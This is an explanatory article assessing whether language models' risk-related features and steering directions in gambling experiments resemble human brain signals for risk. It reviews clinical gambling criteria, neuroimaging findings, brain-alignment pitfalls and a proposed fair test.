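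These results are good evidence that the angles between directions predict the effects of steering in Gemma, and evidence against a single direction for risk attitude, since steering along one should make the model bolder in both games. One explanation is that an investor can take a risk either by choosing a long shot or by staking more, and Gemma may do more of one and less of the other. In LLaMA, the slot-machine direction raised slot-machine bets, but the directions from the other two games had the opposite of the intended effect, even in their own games.

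### Claims that changed between versions

The first version made much stronger claims about SAE features. The researchers ran betting experiments on the GPT, Gemini and Claude models but analyzed the internals of only LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compared 211 games that ended in bankruptcy with 6,189 that the model left voluntarily, and found that 3,365 of the features tested differed reliably between the two groups. They then set individual features to their average value in one group or the other and replayed decisions, with 30 trials per condition.

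The researchers reported 361 "safe" features and 80 "risky" ones that changed behaviour. In risky situations, safe features increased stopping by 28.4% and reduced bankruptcy by 14.2%, while risky features increased bankruptcy by 11.7%. The researchers concluded that such features "directly control" risk-taking and that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level".

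The new version describes its readout evidence as correlational and uses "addiction-like" only for behaviour. It also acknowledges a weakness in the original comparison, since a voluntary stop can follow either cautious play or a lucky run. A feature that differs between the two endings might therefore track winnings. Selecting features by their measured effects could also have inflated the reported effects. With 30 trials, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so among more than a thousand features, some will appear to have large effects by chance. Averaging the effects of the features that passed the test would overstate them unless the averages came from new trials.

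The later experiments don't directly refute the earlier ones, because they added a combination of 200 features at layers 14 to 19 of LLaMA, whereas the first version changed single features at layers 25 to 31. LLaMA also went bankrupt far more often in the new games (36%) than in the original ones (3.3%). The claim that individual features control gambling still needs a test on fresh games, which the current version doesn't provide.

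### "Addiction-like" and the clinical criteria

A diagnosis of gambling disorder requires more than reckless betting. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic Criteria for 312.31 Gambling Disorder* require at least four symptoms within 12 months, and the gambling must cause clinically significant distress or impairment. Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Applying the DSM-5 Criteria for Gambling Disorder to Online Gambling*, looked for signs of all nine possible symptoms in the accounts of 982 online gamblers. Their signs provide a useful comparison, because they too rely mostly on behaviour:

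| Symptom | Sign in a gambler's account | Closest measure in the model study |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Hours and days of play | None |
| Tolerance | More active days and deposits over time | None |
| Withdrawal | Abusive messages to staff | None |
| Loss of control | Cancelled withdrawals, removed limits | Raising a goal during play |
| Gambling to escape distress | Very hard to detect | None |
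| Chasing losses | More play and deposits after losses | Betting a larger share after a loss |
| Lying about gambling | Statements that contradict the account | None |
| Harm to relationships or work | Requests from other people | None |
| Relying on others for money | Extra credit cards, requests for bonuses | None |

Of the symptoms of gambling disorder, loss chasing is the closest match to what the model study measures. But the study measures the next bet in the same game, whereas the clinical symptom is returning on another day to win the money back. *Brain Imaging in Gambling Disorder* identifies chasing as the only symptom that gambling disorder doesn't share with substance use disorder, so the closest match is with the symptom least typical of addiction in general.

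Tolerance means needing larger bets to reach the same excitement, so larger bets alone don't show it. The study doesn't measure excitement, or restlessness when a model has to stop, which would be a sign of withdrawal. *Network analysis of DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder* found that withdrawal was the symptom most closely connected to the others in patients seeking treatment, and that tolerance came second in men.

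Lee and colleagues also searched the models' replies for phrases that suggest gambling fallacies, such as the belief that a win is due. Asking the models for a goal made these phrases more common in all six. The count is only a rough guide to the models' reasoning, because it includes phrases such as "my strategy". The paper gives a reply from GPT-4.1-mini as an example of a desire to recover losses, but the reply warns that "increasing bets rapidly can lead to depleting funds if losses continue".

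### Brain imaging of gambling disorder

Gambling disorder has no well-established brain signature to compare the models with. *A Systematic Review on Common and Distinct Neural Correlates of Risk-taking* (Hüpen, Habel and colleagues, 2022) found only four eligible studies that scanned pathological gamblers during risky decisions. Each included 12 or 13 gamblers, and in one study some of them had milder problems. In two of the studies, the gamblers took more risks than healthy people and had more activity in the upper striatum (the putamen in one and the caudate in the other). The other two compared pathological gamblers with occasional ones and found differences in brain activity, mainly in the thalamus and frontal cortex, but none in behaviour.

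None of the four studies reported a difference in the nucleus accumbens or the anterior insula, the regions that feature most in research on ordinary risk taking. They had so few participants that they could easily have missed one. But *Striatal ups or downs?* (Goudriaan, 2023) also reported no difference in the striatum between 24 patients with gambling disorder and 22 healthy people while they waited for possible monetary rewards.

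Results for the ventromedial prefrontal cortex conflict. Hüpen and colleagues describe increased activity there and in the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex across behavioural addictions, while *Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* cites lower activity in gambling disorder. *Loss, gain and choice difficulty in gambling patients* notes that findings also conflict on whether patients are less loss averse than other people.

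Other studies measure craving by showing patients pictures or videos of the substance or activity they crave. *Psychedelic therapy in the treatment of addiction* describes an experiment in which gamblers responded more strongly than healthy people to gambling cues in the left insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Gamblers with more craving had more cue-related activity in the insula on both sides and in the ventral striatum. Ishikawa, Katsuragi and colleagues (2025), in *Amygdala–Ventral Striatum Functional Connectivity Underlies Craving in Gambling Disorder*, link craving to the connection between the amygdala and the ventral striatum.

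The gambling study has no equivalent of these experiments because it recorded activity only when a model had a bet to make. Researchers could show a model a description of a slot machine during an unrelated task and measure activity along the behaviour-built direction. A stronger response after a long run of gambling than after an equally long run of neutral choices would be a little closer to cue reactivity, but the difference could still come from the gambling text in the prompt rather than from a lasting desire.

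The imaging studies also compare people with gambling disorder to people without it, whereas the model study compares bold and cautious bets by the same model. The model's weights stay fixed throughout these games, so nothing it does in one game can change how it plays the next. Gambling disorder involves months of repeated behaviour, and a single scan can't show whether a brain difference came before the heavy gambling or resulted from it. Researchers could separate cause from effect in a model by training one copy on many gambling games, leaving another unchanged, and comparing their activity and bets on the same new game.

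## When a shared label supports a claim of shared mechanism

Researchers have attached the word "risk" to activity in the anterior insula and to several features and directions inside language models. An argument that brains and models therefore handle risk in the same way needs four premises:

1. Activity in a brain region tracks a risk variable, such as outcome variance.
2. A feature in a language model tracks the same variable.
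3. Each of these signals predicts or changes risky choices.
4. Systems that are alike in these ways share a mechanism.

A mechanism here means the parts and steps that turn the description of a gamble into a choice. The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

### Reverse inference

Reverse inference means concluding that a mental process occurred because a brain region often linked to it was active. Someone who sees insula activity in a scan and reports that the volunteer was worried about risk has made one. The psychologist Russell Poldrack analysed the problem in 2006 with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of the process given the activity:

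P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) · P(process) / P(activity)

Suppose the insula is active in 80% of tasks that involve risk and in 40% of tasks that don't. If half of all tasks involve risk, seeing insula activity raises the probability that a task involves risk from 50% to 67%. If only a tenth of tasks involve risk, it raises the probability from 10% to 18%. The inference is weak in both cases because the insula is also often active in tasks that don't involve risk.

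The card-game experiments mostly avoid this problem. Preuschoff and colleagues manipulated the variance and measured the response, so they argued from the task to the activity. The problem returns when someone describes the same activity as anxiety or caution, which the experiment didn't manipulate.

Researchers can make the same mistake with labels for SAE features if they conclude that a model is weighing up risk because a feature labelled "financial risk" is active on a new prompt. But they can measure how reliable this inference is by running the model on millions of passages and counting how often the feature is active when the text has nothing to do with risk. They can't do the same with brain scans, because no volunteer could read millions of passages in a scanner.

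### One label for different variables

The argument also fails if the two signals track different variables. Most "risk" features in language models respond to text about debt, danger or caution rather than to the spread of possible outcomes.

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) group SAE features by the tasks that activate them, and warn that a shared task label doesn't imply the same computation. They give the example of memory, where a person has to store information and recall it later, but a language model may still have it in the prompt. The same applies to gambling, where a person must remember earlier wins and losses but a model can look them up in the prompt.

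### Predicting a choice and changing it

The word "or" in the third premise allows a prediction on one side to match an intervention on the other. Most of the evidence is of this kind. Insula activity predicts some human choices, while steering changes language models' choices.

A direction that predicts a model's choices doesn't necessarily change them when added to the model's activity. In the slot-machine experiments, a readout direction predicted a model's next bet, but adding it had no reliable effect on the model's bets. Conversely, a steering vector may change a model's choices without resembling anything the model does without steering.

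A stronger premise would require evidence, in both systems, that natural changes in the signal predict choices and that deliberately changing the signal shifts choices in the same direction.

### Several mechanisms for one function

Suppose the variable does match and both signals affect choices. The systems could still work differently, because there are several ways to calculate the same variance:

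- Squared distances: subtract the expected value from each payoff, square the results and average them, Σ p · (x − EV)².
- Squared payoffs: average the squares of the payoffs and subtract the square of the expected value, Σ p · x² − EV².
- Learning from outcomes: keep a running estimate and adjust it after each outcome by a fraction of the risk prediction error.

For an even chance of $0 or $100, the first two methods give exactly 2,500, and the third settles close to that value after many outcomes. Three players using different methods could therefore make the same choices.

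A researcher could tell the methods apart by raising the system's internal signal for expected value from $50 to $60 just before the system calculates the variance. With squared distances, the estimate would rise to 0.5 × 60² + 0.5 × 40² = 2,600. With squared payoffs, it would fall to 5,000 − 60² = 1,400. The running estimate wouldn't change until another outcome arrived.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms. The Cambridge Gambling Task, in which players bet at known odds, provides an example. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared people with five language models on this task and found that people raised their bets markedly as the odds became more one-sided, while the models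 raised theirs less. Patients with insula damage also adjust their bets less to the odds, but the models have no insula, so insula damage cannot explain their similar behavior.

### Learning about risk from text

Language models learn from text in which people describe gambles, warn about debt and recommend bonds to nervous investors. A model could learn that talk of financial risk usually comes before a move into bonds. Its features would then resemble human risk signals because human behaviour shaped the text, even if the model never estimated how much the possible outcomes vary.

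This explanation is most plausible for Centaur, a model trained specifically to predict people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments to create Centaur. It predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Da Pelo and colleagues find this unsurprising because it was trained to match human choices.

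Critics also suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of the model's advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices, which can help predict the next choice without any information about the task. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a test in which researchers changed multiple-choice questions to include the instruction "Please choose option A". Centaur kept choosing the answers that had been correct before the change.

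But a model can learn both descriptions and calculations from text. If a passage gives the price someone paid for an unusual gamble, calculating the gamble's value may be the best way to predict that price. In the choices between gambles and sure amounts that Marks and Vollberg collected, GPT-5-nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and 0.2% when it was lower. A model that had learned only to be wary of gambling wouldn't choose this way.

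The same data give less support for a stable attitude to variance. When the expected values were equal, GPT-5-nano took the gamble 14% of the time with separate prompts and 44% of the time in the joint format. Its preference for higher expected value was almost the same in both formats.

### Similar problems and similar solutions

Defenders of the comparison can reply that similar problems often produce similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes because focusing light through a lens is a good way to form an image. Any system that chooses between uncertain options might benefit from estimating the average and spread of each option's payoffs. If so, a model could have come to represent variance for the same reason brains did, even though it learned from text.

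How much this reply supports depends on the level of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in the book *Vision* (1982):

| Level | What it describes | Example for outcome variance |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | What the system calculates and why | The spread of payoffs, used to value a gamble |
| Algorithm | The representations and steps it uses | Squared distances, squared payoffs or a running estimate |
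| Implementation | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Neurons and synapses, or computer chips |

Convergence is mainly evidence that two systems compute similar things. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that an aeroplane flies by a very different mechanism from a bird. Both need lift and get it from wings, but only the bird flaps them. Similarly, a brain and a language model could both calculate variance and have little else in common.

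A shared computation would still be an important finding. It would mean that the same change to a gamble, such as widening its payoffs while keeping the average fixed, should change the signal in both systems. But it requires evidence, because the two systems may not face the same problem. An animal that gambles badly can starve, whereas a language model in its initial training is penalised only for predicting text badly, so its task may depend more often on what people say about variance than on variance itself.

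A language model's internal activity can also suggest ideas about how people make choices, even if the model doesn't use the same algorithm they do. Sun and colleagues looked for features that were active when a language model predicted people's choices well in a two-step reward task. These features suggested additions to a standard psychological model, such as changing strategy when uncertain. On new data from 206 people, the standard model had an error score of 268.8 and the revised model scored 262.5, after a penalty for extra parameters. A psychological model revised from behaviour alone scored 268.7.

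### A hard case: the insula and the "financial risk" feature

Cautious investing is one of the closest apparent matches between the brain and a language model. In Kuhnen and Knutson's stock-picking task, and in the larger analysis by Mortazavi and colleagues, higher activity in the anterior insula came before safe choices. When Chen and colleagues strengthened a language model's "financial risk" feature, the model moved money from shares to bonds. Researchers associate both signals with risk, and an increase in either was followed by safer choices.

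The agreement in direction is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A signal that affects a choice between shares and bonds can only shift it toward one or the other, so two unrelated signals would agree half the time. The insula's direction also isn't consistent, since it was more active before risky choices in the study of hungry men.

The kinds of evidence also differ. Insula activity predicted choices, but these studies didn't manipulate it. Chen and colleagues did manipulate the feature, but they couldn't test whether its natural activity predicts choices because they repeated a single prompt. At each steering strength, the feature's activity just before the answer began was the same in every run, so the answers differed only because words were sampled at random.

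It is also unclear whether the feature changed the model's attitude to risk. In the same paper, strengthening a "positivity" feature made the model classify more news about companies as good. Steering can therefore change how a model assesses an investment, and the "financial risk" feature may have lowered its estimates of share returns. Asking the steered model to forecast those returns would test this.

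To tell a real likeness from a coincidence, researchers should look for shared details that caution alone wouldn't predict. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the insula responded to small chances of both large wins and large losses. A signal that tracked only bad outcomes would respond only to the losses. If the language model's risk feature also responds to both when the prompt gives only amounts and odds, that would be stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

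Removing the feature would be an even better test. If the feature only makes the model cautious, removing it should make the model bolder whatever the odds. Insula damage instead seems to make people respond less to the odds. If removing the feature did the same to the model, coincidence would be a much less likely explanation.

Until researchers run such tests, the case shows only that two signals associated with risk can go with caution in some investment tasks.

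### Direct comparisons with brain scans

Some researchers compare the two systems directly by giving people and a language model the same text, then using the model's internal activity to predict the response of each voxel or brain region. They fit this mapping on part of the data and test it on the rest.

*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) did this with SAE features. Eight people listened to 200 sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner. The researchers ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and predicted each voxel's response from the model's SAE features and from surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words were under the model. With an average of about 18 features per voxel, the predictions were nearly as accurate as those from the full residual stream.

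In voxels that responded to hard-to-process sentences, adding the features to surprisal did not improve predictions of activity. In voxels that responded to abstract or concrete meaning, adding the features improved them a lot. For example, a feature for descriptions of places and scenes predicted lower activity in 156 of the 160 voxels that responded more to abstract sentences.

The most persuasive result concerns ten features that mostly respond to text about people. The researchers found them by studying a small cluster of voxels, then searched the rest of the left hemisphere for voxels with the same pattern. Five of the eight people had more than a few such voxels. In those five, 80% of the matching voxels lay in a region associated with thinking about other people's minds, compared with 23% of the other voxels that the features predicted well. The search used no information about location,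 so the features themselves identified a meaningful part of the brain.

Lepori and colleagues use the label "Failure" for one of the features that often helped predict voxels. It responds to text about destruction and error, including economic damage. This does not establish that brains and models share a risk representation, because the volunteers only listened to sentences, and "failure" is closer to hazard than to variance. Two other common features turned out to reflect the number of tokens in a sentence, so a feature can predict brain activity for a mundane reason.

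Binz and colleagues came closer to studying decisions by using scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a two-step reward task. They recorded Centaur's residual stream before each choice and after each result. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than the original Llama model's did, although Centaur was not trained on brain data. In a second comparison, using scans of five people reading sentences, Centaur's advantage was tiny and not statistically significant at any single layer.

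Sun and colleagues also used scans of ten people doing a two-step task. Their groups of SAE features had an average correlation of 0.355 with brain activity, compared with 0.339 for BERT, a much older language model. Predicting most of the predictable activity therefore didn't require anything specific to the newer model's features.

No published study appears to have compared a language model's internal activity with brain scans of people choosing between gambles with stated odds. In the two-step task, people learn from experience which choices are rewarded, so the scans can't isolate a response to known variance. In other comparisons, Xiao, Du and Lin studied deductive reasoning (*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*), and Tenenbaum, Mattar and Tomov studied people playing games.

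### What an alignment score can show

Researchers often call the accuracy of such predictions "brain alignment". A high score doesn't show that the model works like the brain. As *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* explains, a model that closely resembled the brain should predict its activity, but a model can also do so without resembling the brain.

Timing alone can produce a high score for predicting brain activity. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, built a baseline with no information about language, only about which sentences came close together in time. Brain scans drift slowly, so neighbouring measurements resemble each other. When the researchers assigned sentences to the training and test data at random, the baseline predicted brain activity at least as well as GPT-2 XL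 did on three datasets. When they held out whole passages or stories, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed clearly above zero.

Hadidi and colleagues also found that word position and word rate fully explained the scores of untrained models. They stress that many studies avoid these problems. For example, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a separate scanning block, and Lepori and colleagues checked that features from the wrong sentences predicted worse.

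*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter tests to three sets of electrical and magnetic brain recordings. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a baseline of simple variables, but none met the full standard, which also required beating random or scrambled versions of the model's activity. The same methods did detect similarities between repeated recordings in one dataset. But only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity, so the result is weak evidence about models that predict brain activity well.

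Results can also change when predictions are tested on new material. Harel (2025), in *Brittle Brain Encoding*, predicted the brain activity of people playing Super Mario Bros. using three sources: a trained game-playing program, an untrained one, and the contents of the game's memory. All three did about equally well on the levels used for fitting, but none worked on new levels.

Two studies, however, suggest that some alignment between models and brains reflects information that matters for language, though they don't show that the same is true for risk. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brains remained after reducing the number of dimensions and using other measures of similarity. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, found that models trained to be worse at predicting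 brain activity also became worse at language tasks.

### Grading the comparisons

The strength of the case depends on what someone claims is alike:

| Claimed likeness | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | People and models tend to prefer higher expected value, but differ in loss aversion and in how far they adjust bets to the odds | Partial |
| Encoded variable | Brain signals follow variance or something close to it, while model features mostly follow hazard, topic or success | Weak |
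| Geometry | Nobody has compared the two systems' activity patterns for the same gambles | Untested |
| Causal role | Steering changes models' choices and brain damage changes people's, but in different tasks | Suggestive |
| Learning | Dopamine errors change synapses, while the errors found in models at most affect later choices in the same prompt | Weak |
| Anatomy | A feature is a direction in the model's activity and has no location like a brain region's | None |
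| Feeling | No experiment shows that a model feels anything when it gambles | None |

Geometry means which gambles produce similar patterns of activity. Researchers calculate how similar the brain's activity patterns are for each pair of gambles, do the same for the model, and correlate the two lists. Sun and colleagues used a related method for language and found a correlation of 0.77 in one brain network. But they calculated the similarities from written descriptions of what brain regions and groups of features do, so the result shows that the descriptions are alike, but not that the activity is.

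For learning, the name "dopamine neurons" is only an analogy, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

The low grade for feeling doesn't rule out a functional counterpart to fear or excitement, and the experiments with emotion vectors support the existence of one. But brain comparisons help little here. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found that social and emotional content was one of the two main areas where language models failed to predict brain responses to stories.

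### A fair test

A fair test would give people and language models the same gambles, and would vary expected value, variance and the chance of a loss independently. These eight gambles do so, with payoffs in dollars:

| Expected value | Variance | 32% chance of a loss | 8% chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | −6, 4 or 14 | −16, 4 or 24 |
| 8 | 64 | −2, 8 or 18 | −12, 8 or 28 |
| 4 | 256 | −16, 4 or 24 | −36, 4 or 44 |
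| 8 | 256 | −12, 8 or 28 | −32, 8 or 48 |

In each gamble, the lowest and highest payoffs are equally likely, and the middle payoff has the remaining probability. In the top left gamble, for example, the probabilities are 32%, 36% and 32%, so the variance is 0.32 × 10² + 0.32 × 10² = 64. Every gamble is symmetric, so skewness is always zero. Gambles with a lower chance of loss have a larger maximum loss, so a signal that rises with the chance of loss can't simply reflect the size of the maximum loss.

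Two of the payoff sets appear twice. The payoffs −16, 4 and 24 have a variance of 256 with one set of probabilities and 64 with the other. A probe that responds only to large numbers would give the same output for both gambles. Stating some gambles in cents would add another control by making the numbers a hundred times larger without changing what the player can win or lose. A full experiment would need many more amounts chosen in the same way.

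Researchers should also vary the wording. They could describe the same gamble as a lottery, a wheel of fortune or an investment, give the odds as "8%" or "8 in 100", and leave out words such as "risky" and "safe". They could fit their predictions on some wordings and test them on others. In the scanner, people would read the gamble and see the sure alternative a few seconds later, so that activity during the wait couldn't reflect a decision to press a particular button.

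Researchers would fit the same equation to each voxel and to the model's activity, with separate terms for expected value, variance and the chance of a loss. They would repeat the analysis with an untrained copy of the model and with surface features such as token count and the largest number. They would hold out whole scanning blocks to avoid the timing problem that Hadidi and colleagues found.

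Brain data are noisy, so scores should be compared with a noise ceiling, the best score any prediction could be expected to achieve. Suppose a voxel's responses to the same gambles correlate at 0.36 between two repetitions. A perfect prediction of the repeatable part would then correlate at only √0.36 = 0.6 with a single repetition, and a model that scores 0.3 would reach half the ceiling. Predicting one person's activity from another's would provide a second benchmark.

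If the brain and the model both track variance, their signals will correlate for that reason alone. Evidence of a closer likeness would have to come from what remains after subtracting the effects of all three variables. For example, both might respond more strongly to the same unusual gambles than the variables predict. Researchers could use the model to find new gambles for which it predicts an especially strong or weak insula response, then test those predictions by scanning new people. Tuckute and Fedorenko (2023) describe a similar experiment with language, in which sentences chosen using a GPT-based model raised or lowered activity in the language areas of new volunteers.

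The last stage is to write down predictions and then intervene on the model. Steering along its variance direction should change its choices but not its reported average payoff or chance of a loss. Steering along its expected-value direction should change the reported average. If the model calculates variance using either squared distances from the average or squared payoffs, this second intervention would also show which. Researchers have no comparable way to raise only the expected-value signal in a person, so they can't yet check whether people use the same method.

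Researchers could, however, ask patients with insula damage to play the same gambles. If the insula supplies an estimate of variance, the patients' choices should depend less on variance than other people's do, but just as much on expected value. If it helps people adjust to the odds more generally, the patients' choices should depend less on both. If the supposed counterpart in the model has the same function, removing it should change the model's choices in the same way.

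The claim must also be able to fail the test. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) sets out the principle that data are poor evidence for a claim if the method had almost no chance of exposing the claim's flaws. The claim of a shared variance signal should fail if the untrained copy predicts insula activity as well as the trained model does, if the model's signal changes when dollars are converted to cents, or if steering that signal changes the payoffs the model reports as much as it changes the model's choices.
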